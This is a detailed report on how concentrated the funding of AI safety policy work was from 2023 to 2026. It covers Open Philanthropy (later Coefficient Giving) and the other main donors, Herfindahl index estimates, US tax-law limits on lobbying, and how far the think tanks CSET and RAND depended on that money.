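# Concentration of AI safety policy funding in a few philanthropic sources

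## Who paid for AI safety policy work in 2023?

AI safety policy work is research, staffing and advocacy that aims to change what governments do about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems safer, is separate, though the same donors often pay for both. In 2023, think tanks and university centres wrote papers and briefed officials. Fellowship programmes placed people with technical training in government offices and covered their pay. Advocacy groups published open letters and pressed legislators to act. Most of these groups were non-profits that relied on grants, and a large part of the grant money came from a few people who had made fortunes in technology.

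*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field by Campos and Schiff, identifies three events that pushed AI safety policy work into the news in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, resigned from Google and cited the risks of AI. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Philanthropy sustained both non-profits.

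In autumn 2023, the US issued an executive order on AI and Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) claims that groups funded by Open Philanthropy contributed to both. Alexander Berger was the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly spends the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He was describing his own organization's record, and he acknowledges that the role of its funding in the year's events was sometimes modest.

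### Why the field began with private patrons

Campos and Schiff begin their history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of machines as capable as people, but in 2005 it turned to the danger that such machines might pose. In the same decade, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival in general. A small group of private donors paid for the early work, and the investor Peter Thiel was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's lead donor.

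Other funders seem unlikely to have paid for this work. The field had no degree programmes or recognised experts, so research councils lacked the signals they usually use to pick out good proposals. Campos and Schiff describe funders backing people when no established mark of credibility existed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the subject when the grantmaker began funding in 2015, and that the grants felt highly speculative. A private donor can make such grants without having to persuade anyone else.

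Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, took shape around 2011 and gradually drew in the same people. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. A year later Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, built up its programme on AI risk, and it soon became the field's main grantmaker. According to Campos and Schiff, the field's outlook changed along with its funders. The older circle expected AI to leap ahead suddenly and thought the technical problem was close to intractable. The newcomers expected more gradual progress, which would leave time for governments to learn and for rules to have an effect, so they saw policy work as worth funding.

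Campos and Schiff date the large shift towards policy to 2023 and write that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants in the area. Berger is more cautious, describing the 2023 expansion in catastrophic-risk work as more in staff than in money. Both accounts can be true, since policy grants could have grown while total catastrophic-risk funding barely changed.

### From a fortune to a grantee

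Moskovitz's wealth comes from Facebook, now Meta, and from Asana, a software company he co-founded later. He and Tuna meant to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes, according to an early post on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the most cost-effective places to give. In 2012 the couple created the Good Ventures Foundation. Tuna is its president and Moskovitz its secretary and treasurer, according to Good Ventures.

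Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna formed a partnership with GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that most people had advised them to follow their passions and that the advice had not taken them far. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

By 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants, but separate legal entities held the money: the Good Ventures Foundation and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up the money, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the charity on where to send it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied largely on the recommendations of Open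 Philanthropy's staff.

Open Philanthropy had no standard application procedure. A staff member, often the programme officer for the subject, investigated a possible grantee, generally starting with an hour's conversation and taking one to three months. The investigator then wrote up the case for senior leadership, and together they decided whether to approve the grant conditionally, usually within two weeks. Finally, Open Philanthropy sent a formal recommendation to the foundation or the community foundation, which did its own legal checks and paid the grant. In 2023, the median time from the start of this last stage to payment was 25 days for US non-profits outside universities.

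Open Philanthropy's partners could legally refuse the grants it recommended, but they made over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 it had formally recommended since its beginning. Most of the exceptions were cancelled at the grantee's own request. In practice, then, Open Philanthropy chose the grantees at the conditional approval stage. *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an older Open Philanthropy account, describes a policy that gave each programme officer discretion over up to a tenth of their grantmaking, after a much shorter review.

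The donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, still had a role. They sat on the boards of both the company that employed the grant staff and the affiliated research non-profit. They also decided the largest question, how to divide money between catastrophic risks and global health, on the staff's advice. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy "recommends grants" and did not control the couple's personal resources. He added that Tuna had lately become more involved, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. A 99.5% approval rate is also what one would expect if staff knew the donors well and did not propose grants the donors would reject.

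### What foundation money could buy

US tax law shaped how this money could be used in Washington. Donors can deduct gifts to charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, and foundations can give to them with little paperwork. In return, these charities must stay out of election campaigns and may lobby only within limits. Lobbying here means only trying to influence specific legislation, either by taking a position on it with legislators and their staff or by urging the public to do so. By default, lobbying must remain an insubstantial part of a charity's activities, a limit with no set number. Most charities can instead choose a formula that lets them spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their charitable spending and falling percentages above that, up to $1 million a year. Under the formula, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend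 $250,000 of it on lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation, legally a "social welfare" organisation, may lobby without limit for its purpose and do some electoral work, as long as electoral work is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Private foundations such as the Good Ventures Foundation face tighter rules than either public charities or 501(c)(4) organisations. They must pay tax on money they earmark for lobbying, but they may give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own allowance.

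Foundations could easily fund research, fellowships, conferences and briefings, but not a campaign for a particular bill. To support such a campaign, a donor had to give to a 501(c)(4), without the tax advantage. Open Philanthropy had an affiliated 501(c)(4), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, but most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended went to charities, and it warned that grants involving lobbying might take a few months to process.

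The limits on lobbying by charities constrained AI safety policy work less in 2023 than one might expect, because they cover legislation but not executive action. A charity could advise the White House on an executive order or help prepare a summit without using any of its lobbying allowance. Much of the year's policy on severe AI risks took those forms.

### The other donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money as a co-founder of Skype. He has sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute since its founding in 2014 and has given to it. By 2023 he gave mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking process that began in 2019 and usually ran two rounds a year. It was the second-largest source of AI safety grants, after Open Philanthropy.

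Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made one huge gift, using tokens he had not sought. According to Fortune (2021), the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent him more than half of all its tokens, and he permanently removed most of them from circulation. In 2021 he gave some of the rest to the Future of Life Institute. That gift is usually valued at about $665 million, which is the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, but a holder who sells a large block of a volatile token cannot count on getting that price.

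The institute's own accounts suggest a smaller sum. According to its *2023 financial statement*, the Future of Life Institute held net assets of $537 million at the start of 2022. That year it lost $151 million on its investments, paid out $373 million in grants to recipients the statement does not name, and ended with under $12 million. Subtracting the losses from the opening balance leaves about $386 million for the institute to use. This figure is rough because the opening balance includes any money from other donors and excludes whatever the institute spent in 2021.

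Future of Life Institute's net assets fell to $1.2 million in 2023, but it may have had much more money available, depending on where the $373 million went. Its *Finances* page describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment and reports that such funds covered most of a $46 million budget in 2025, a year of limited fundraising. The most likely explanation is that much of the money moved to affiliated bodies that hold it for the institute's purposes. The 2023 statement lists sums owed to and by related parties, but this does not confirm the explanation. The institute calls the gift unconditional and says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. An endowment of this kind means an organisation does not have to ask donors for next year's budget, and hardly any other group in the field had one.

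The last two funders directed other people's money. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors on where to give. Coefficient Giving (2025), the successor to Open Philanthropy, lists it among the advisory groups it supported with early operating grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, founded in 2017, pools donations, many from people in the effective altruism movement, and makes mostly small grants, often to individuals. The fund had received a large part of its income from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the fund and Open Philanthropy began to separate, and Open Philanthropy switched to matching other donors' gifts up to a limit. An applicant with grants from Open Philanthropy, Longview's clients and the Long-Term Future Fund could therefore have three funders but still owe much of that support to one fortune.

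### The loss of FTX

The FTX Future Fund was another large donor for most of 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started it in February of that year, and it quickly began to support some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. In November FTX collapsed and its fraud came to light. Grantees who had hired staff or signed leases because they had been promised grants learned that the money would not arrive, or that they might have to return it. Open Philanthropy took applications from grantees affected by the collapse and funded some of them.

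Most of the loss was in expected future grants rather than those already paid. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, a forecast he calls very wrong in hindsight. The fund's disappearance cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half.

Where it has no clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the returns to money in a field are logarithmic. If a field with total funding F produces value k ln F, the next dollar produces k/F, so, he argues, when F halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. By that reasoning, the remaining donor should give more when another leaves, and early in 2023 Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in the area and started a large round of hiring. It also raised its standard for such grants, to avoid what Berger calls the "rashness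 and profligacy" of the FTX period. The model is a default assumption that this episode doesn't test, but a funder that follows it will tend to become more dominant in a field whenever another funder leaves.

The surviving funders also lost money in 2022. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half that year, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had recovered about half of that loss by March 2024. The Future of Life Institute had investment losses in the same year. The field's funders had made their money in a small part of the economy, so a bad year there hurt nearly all of them at once.

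A policy group planning its budget at the end of 2022 therefore had two large grantmakers to approach, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, down from three. The Future of Life Institute was a smaller option. Berger wrote that he saw little other philanthropic money in the area. He said he wanted more funders to join and that his staff were working to bring them in.

That aim eventually led Open Philanthropy to rename itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and open its programmes as funds to which any large donor could contribute. By then it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give more than $4 billion across all causes. Control changed little. Tuna now chairs both boards described in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, and Moskovitz sits on each. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in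 2025. At the time of the renaming, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that such donors had given over $300 million in about two years on the organisation's advice, mostly to global health.

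## How concentrated was the money?

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, but a single staff recommended where all the money went. Funding therefore looks less concentrated when counted by donor than when counted by grantmaker. Most quoted totals also combine technical research with policy work, so they are a poor guide to who paid for policy work.

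### Share, index and dependence

The simplest measure of concentration is funder share, the percentage of a field's money that comes from one donor. It doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. A donor who gives half the money has a 50% share whether the other half comes from one other donor or from ten small ones.

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge markets, takes in every donor. To compute it, square each donor's share of the total and add the squares:

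H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1/n when n donors give equal amounts, and 1 when one donor gives everything. It is 0.5 when two donors each give 50% of the money, and 0.275 (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025) when one donor gives 50% and ten others give 5% each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would be just as concentrated, which is two in the two-donor example and about 3.6 in the other. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18 (1,800 on their 10,000-point scale). They wrote that threshold for companies selling goods, so it is only a rough reference for donors.

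Grantee dependence is the share of an organisation's income that comes from one donor. Field-wide figures can't measure it. For example, two hypothetical fields could each spend $40 million a year and get the same share of it from one donor, yet differ in how much individual organisations depend on that donor.

| Invented field | Largest funder share | Herfindahl index | Grantee dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
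| Four donors give $10 million each, and each pays the whole budget of one group | 25% | 0.25 | 100% for all four groups |
| One donor gives $28 million to one large group; three donors give $4 million each, split evenly among six small groups | 70% | 0.52 | 100% for the large group; 33% for each small group |

In the top row, four donors give equal shares, the lowest concentration possible with four donors, yet any of them could close a group by withdrawing. In the bottom row, one donor supplies 70% of the money, but six of the seven groups would lose no funding if it left. A funder's high share of the total therefore makes dependence likely but doesn't prove that any particular group is dependent, and a low share doesn't rule out dependence.

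All three measures also depend on who counts as the donor. Regranting is common enough in this field that the choice can shift a share by several percentage points.

### The estimates for 2023

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese estimated the field's funding by adding up grants from the public databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funds. He included only work on risks from advanced AI. For 2023, he estimated about $46 million from Open Philanthropy and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Long-Term Future Fund granted $6.67 million in total that year, and he guessed that two-thirds of it, about $4.3 million, went to AI safety.

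On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the three funders' money and SFF 37%. The Herfindahl index is 0.47, about the same as for a field with two equal donors. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. If its AI grants drew on that money in proportion, the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune supplied roughly 60% of the total.

McAleese also estimated that companies spent about $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm called Conjecture, then multiplied by the typical salary and doubled the result to cover computing, offices and taxes. The range is wide because he was unsure of the team sizes, allowing anything from 10 to 40 people for Anthropic.

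Adding the companies' $32 million cuts Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 41%. That money matters for working out who paid for safety research, but much less for a think tank looking for its next grant, because the companies spent it on their own staff.

Annual totals also jump around because Open Philanthropy often recorded a grant covering several years in the year it was made. Its average AI safety grant was $1.67 million and its median was $257,000, so a few large grants make up most of the total. One grant of $6.9 million made up 15% of the 2023 figure. McAleese compiled the 2023 data by 2 January 2024, so the count would miss any grant published later. The main tally also excludes public money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million, and the British government announced £100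 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The British sum alone is larger than everything McAleese counted from the three funders, though it was announced funding rather than one year's spending.

### Policy money on its own

McAleese counted funding for AI safety research. His data include a few policy groups, but he did not set out to cover think tanks, congressional fellowships or advocacy, so the 57% figure is weak evidence about who paid for AI safety policy work.

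The best-known figure for policy funding in 2023 is only an order of magnitude. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had spent "tens of millions of dollars" on AI and biosecurity researchers at think tanks including RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reproduces the passage. The figure has no start date and mixes AI with biosecurity.

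The share of AI safety policy money that came from Open Philanthropy in 2023 is unknown. Someone could better estimate how much it gave by classifying each grant in its database as policy or not, but this would be hard because a "general support" grant pays for whatever the group does, including research and advocacy. Calculating the share would also require knowing what everyone else gave to the same work, including gifts to 501(c)(4) advocacy organisations, which need not disclose their donors to the public. Any precise percentage therefore rests on a guess about the total.

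Coefficient Giving's figures give a rough upper limit on its published policy funding for 2025. It put its technical AI safety grants at $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024. (McAleese's figure for 2023 is also $46 million, but this is a coincidence, since the years and definitions differ.) Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants for 2025 came to about $400 million. That leaves about $243 million for everything else, including policy, training programmes, field-building and perhaps some projects on other catastrophic risks. Policy work got some part of that, plus any policy grants it did not publish.

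The likely direction of the error is easier to judge than its size. Companies, universities and science agencies paid for technical research, but there is little sign that they paid for think-tank work on catastrophic risk, so policy work probably had fewer funding sources. But the Future of Life Institute, the field's best-endowed advocacy group, could spend its own money. Funding for think tanks and fellowships was therefore probably more concentrated than funding for the field as a whole, while funding for advocacy was perhaps less concentrated.

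### The count for 2025 and 2026

A digest of AI safety funders, compiled in the summer of 2026 for grant seekers and prospective donors, covers technical and policy work together. Its amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
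| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no estimate | 1 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 | 109 |

Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also funds animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences gives away money from former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund and Lightcone Commons are platforms that run grant rounds funded by others.

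Coefficient Giving's share is 72% in 2025 and 56% in the forecast for 2026. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.54 for 2025, with 0.52 from Coefficient Giving and 0.02 from the other seven shares. That is equivalent to fewer than two equal donors. The forecast index for 2026 is 0.38, equivalent to between two and three equal donors. Both are well above 0.18, the level at which competition agencies begin to worry. If all the other funders had redirected the $154 million they gave in 2025, they could have replaced well under half of Coefficient Giving's grants.

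Funding looks less concentrated when measured by number of grants. Manifund made more grants than Coefficient Giving in 2025, 234 to 226. But Manifund's averaged about $26,000 and Coefficient Giving's about $1.8 million, so those who could get started with money from another funder were mostly individuals and very small projects. Staff are concentrated too. Coefficient Giving employs 70 of the 109 people on the list, while the OpenAI Foundation has two people to distribute a forecast $250 million. Even if funding becomes less concentrated, most of the people who can investigate grantees will still work at Coefficient Giving.

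Some money appears in the figures twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has started making its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund, and Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund all helped to start Lightcone Commons. The sums are small, and removing BlueDot and Lightcone Commons from the 2026 column changes Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point.

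The guesswork matters much more, because for 2025 the compiler could count only the grants that Coefficient Giving had published. That list has 226 grants for all AI safety work, but Coefficient Giving wrote that its technical team alone made more than 200 in the area. Unless that team made nearly all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, some are missing from the list and the true share for 2025 is above 72%.

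The forecast for 2026 is even less certain. For Longview, the compiler doubled the roughly $177 million rise in its published running total between December and June. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate of how much of a planned $1 billion, spread over several causes, will go to AI. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI safety alone would roughly equal its giving to all causes in 2025. In March 2026 Berger wrote that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, though he hoped it would. By late July he was saying that the organisation "might grow a lot". Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the forecast depends on these entries.

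| Assumption | Coefficient Giving's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as the digest has it | 72% | 0.54 |
| 2025, adding the Future of Life Institute's own $46 million budget | 67% | 0.47 |
| 2026, as the digest has it | 56% | 0.38 |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 65% | 0.48 |
| 2026, if Coefficient Giving's AI grants stay at $400 million | 34% | 0.26 |

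In every row the field is highly concentrated by the competition agencies' standard, but it is uncertain how far concentration fell between the two years. Coefficient Giving's share drops furthest if its giving fails to grow. Its 2026 share is better given as a range, from about a third to about two-thirds, than as 56%.

### Why critics arrive at larger totals

Critics of the field most often quote the funding totals published by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. Her totals have grown nearly sixfold in under three years, partly because donors gave more and partly because she changed what she counted.

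In December 2023 she wrote, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She used public grant data and counted mainly Open Philanthropy, with SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund as smaller sources. She left out spending on matters such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. McAleese's cumulative figures for the same four funders roughly support her total. They are $336 million for Open Philanthropy, $53 million for SFF, $32 million for the FTX Future Fund and $10 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they come to $431 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 78%. Her total covers nearly a decade of research and field-building, so reading it as a lobbying budget would be badly misleading.

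She then noted in a post on X, preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, that the $500 million total and another summary's total of $883 million both omitted the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Including that gift raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By November 2025, the commonly cited figure was "more than $1 billion", which Fortune (2025), citing her, attributed to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

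Each total would be about $280 million lower if the gift were counted as roughly $386 million, the amount implied by the institute's accounts, instead of $665 million. The gift was also capital, so totals that include it don't measure what the field spent.

Including Buterin's $665 million gift makes the movement look richer and Open Philanthropy look less dominant. With the gift, the total is $1.1 billion, Buterin is the largest single source, and Open Philanthropy must have supplied less than half.

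In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. Her total includes past grants, transfers of capital and projected commitments, so the 71% is not directly comparable to the digest's 72%, which covers only giving in 2025.

At 71%, Coefficient Giving's share would be about $2.04 billion. McAleese counts $336 million up to 2023, and the digest lists $400 million for 2025. Even if 2024 had matched 2025, which is unlikely given how fast the technical grants grew, the total would be only about $1.1 billion. Part of the remaining $900 million may be grants that fell outside McAleese's definition of research or never appeared in public lists. The rest is probably money not yet paid out.

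Adding the three kinds of money together can overstate the total in two ways. A donor's $100 million can be counted twice, once when it goes into a non-profit vehicle and again when the vehicle grants it out. Commitments can also go unpaid, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees found in 2022.

The Bull Moose Project, an American advocacy group, arrived at a still larger total. It found that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post story quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Pixel Envy's writer calls the presentation deceptive, and the numbers support this. The story puts gifts to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The rest presumably went to other causes.

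The Bull Moose Project's $37.8 billion figure may come from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). In that article, $37.8 billion is the combined value of pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, at a company valuation of $380 billion. If that is the source, the Bull Moose Project counted the co-founders' future charitable giving, to any cause, as money behind AI safety advocacy.

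### Would new donors be independent?

Those pledges still matter for the field's future because they are part of a much larger expected flow of money. Berger forecast in September 2026 that new AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Berger presented this as a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure of at least $37 billion a year.

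The $40 billion covers all causes. If 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the digest's forecast for the entire field in 2026. Berger's organisation has already directed some of its expected growth to global health, raising its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July.

Anthropic listed in the autumn at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, the co-founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price, but many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. Very little of this money could have reached grantees in 2026.

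Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile account of effective altruism, predicts that newly rich AI employees will turn to a small group of existing grantmakers, naming Coefficient Giving and Longview. This is plausible because few people who become rich at thirty have a grantmaking staff, and Coefficient Giving expanded its team for working with outside donors from two people to ten in 2025. Personal ties also support the prediction. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, points out that Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Berger has said that he does not expect Coefficient Giving "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". He may well be right about philanthropy as a whole, but Coefficient Giving could still oversee most of the money in AI safety.

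If the new donors go through the same advisers, the Herfindahl index will depend on who counts as the donor. Suppose forty Anthropic employees each give $10 million on the advice of one grantmaker. The index is 0.025, which is very low concentration, if each employee counts as a donor, but it is 1, the maximum, if the grantmaker counts as the only donor.

New corporate money may also do little for policy work. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving anywhere. The fund could still support research and fellowships, but campaigns for a bill would have to rely on employees' personal money, and those donors would find few groups to fund. Leicht argues in *The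 Flood* (July 2026) that AI safety policy in Washington has only a handful of advocacy organisations, with similar tactics, so donors will either pour money into those few or hold back. New donors who all fund the same groups would diversify the sources of money without adding recipients.

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson puts at about $130 billion, and most of what Anthropic's founders and staff can give away is Anthropic stock. The value of the co-founders' pledges tripled between March and the listing, and it can fall as quickly. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget will rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

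The usual measures of concentration don't capture the risk that several donors lose money at once. If ten donors each give 10% of a field's money, its Herfindahl index is 0.10, which looks healthy. But if eight of them hold their wealth in Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies lose 80% of their value, and those donors cut their giving in proportion, the field loses 64% of its money. AI safety policy funding was far more concentrated in 2025, yet a repeat of 2022, when Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half, would have cut the field's funding by 36%, again assuming that grants followed assets.

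The older donors may offer less of a cushion than one would hope. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz's direct exposure looks modest. In November 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated his and Tuna's Anthropic stake at $500 million, compared with about $21 billion in his personal fortune and Good Ventures combined. The couple had already moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake must be worth several times more after the listing, but any larger dependence on AI would have to come from Meta and the wider stock market.

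Chen asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model, Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That would make the correlation close to a hedge, because funding would rise and fall with the danger, but only if a stall in AI caused the crash. Chen gives the counterexample of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's system, in which case the donors' shares would collapse while AI development continued.

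## How far did think tanks depend on Open Philanthropy?

In 2023, Open Philanthropy provided about 6% of the RAND Corporation's income and about 95% of the publicly recorded income of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. RAND received more money, $26.7 million against CSET's $19.1 million, but it is a much larger research organisation, with about 2,300 employees, and works mainly for the US government.

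Both sums come from Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023 (*Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*). The return also lists $1.5 million in grants paid to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. Together the three received $47.3 million, about 15% of what the foundation paid out to all causes.

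The think-tank payments total slightly more than the $46 million McAleese gives for Open Philanthropy's AI safety research grants in 2023, though about $11 million of that think-tank money was for biosecurity. The think-tank figures are minimums because Open Philanthropy recommended some grants from its account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which files its own tax return.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

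In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy later added $8 million for general support, mainly for work on security and AI, according to Good Ventures. A third grant of $42 million followed in 2021. After that grant, CSET put its total funding at over $100 million and expected the money to last through 2025.

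The three grants total $105 million. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described Open Philanthropy as the source of almost all CSET's funding but mentioned only the first and third grants. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported a total of $97 million, the sum of the same two.

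CSET has no published accounts to check "almost all" against, because it is part of Georgetown, which files one tax return for the whole university, so its dependence has to be estimated from grants. Georgetown's size gives the centre little protection, because CSET relies on donors outside the university.

Open Philanthropy's $105 million averages $15 million a year over 2019 to 2025. The largest other grants on record came from the Hewlett Foundation, which supported CyberAI, a CSET programme on how AI changes cyberattacks and defences. The foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million over two years from November 2019, and its records list another $3 million over three years from March 2022, or about $1 million a year in 2023. Open Philanthropy's share of the two funders' combined $16 million is 94%. The share is 95% if the $15 million average is replaced with the $19.1 million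 that Good Ventures paid in the year to June 2023.

Both percentages are probably a little high, because they leave out any income that CSET's donors and clients have not published, such as government contracts. But to bring Open Philanthropy's share down to two-thirds, CSET would have needed $7.5 million a year from other sources, more than seven times what Hewlett gave, so Politico's description is probably right.

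The CyberAI programme must have depended on Open Philanthropy less than the rest of the centre did. Hewlett's $1 million a year would pay for a good part of a small research team, though CyberAI's full budget is unknown. This matters for one criticism of CSET. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny, after moving to the White House in 2021, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, and noted that Open Philanthropy funded the centre. Buchanan ran CyberAI, the CSET programme with the clearest second funder. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy's grants did not cover his time in government.

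### RAND

RAND's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* reports revenue of $467.2 million for October 2022 to September 2023. Government provided $321.8 million of that, or 69%. Another $116.4 million came from other gifts and grants, and most of the rest came from fees and investments.

Politico reported two gifts from Open Philanthropy that spring, $5.5 million in April for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. On those alone, Open Philanthropy supplied 3.3% of RAND's income:

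15.5 / 467.2 = 3.3%

Good Ventures' tax return lists the same two payments and two more, of $10.5 million and $666,667. The four total $26.7 million, or 5.7% of RAND's income. The date of the $10.5 million payment is uncertain. The return covers the period up to 30 June and lists the money as already paid, but Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* gives October 2023, which would put the payment in RAND's next accounting year and cut the share to 3.5%. The 5.7% figure is more likely, because a tax return is better evidence of when money moved than the award date on a website.

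RAND could have done without the gifts. It finished the year with a surplus of $54.2 million, about twice what Good Ventures paid. But charities often record a multi-year gift when a donor promises it, so some of that surplus was probably money for later years.

Open Philanthropy was much more important among RAND's private donors. Its $26.7 million was 23% of RAND's non-government gifts and grants. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* reports that RAND received $9.9 million in philanthropic contributions around 2020, and Open Philanthropy's $26.7 million was nearly three times that amount. The $9.9 million may leave out some private research grants that the tax return includes, so the growth in RAND's private funding is hard to measure exactly.

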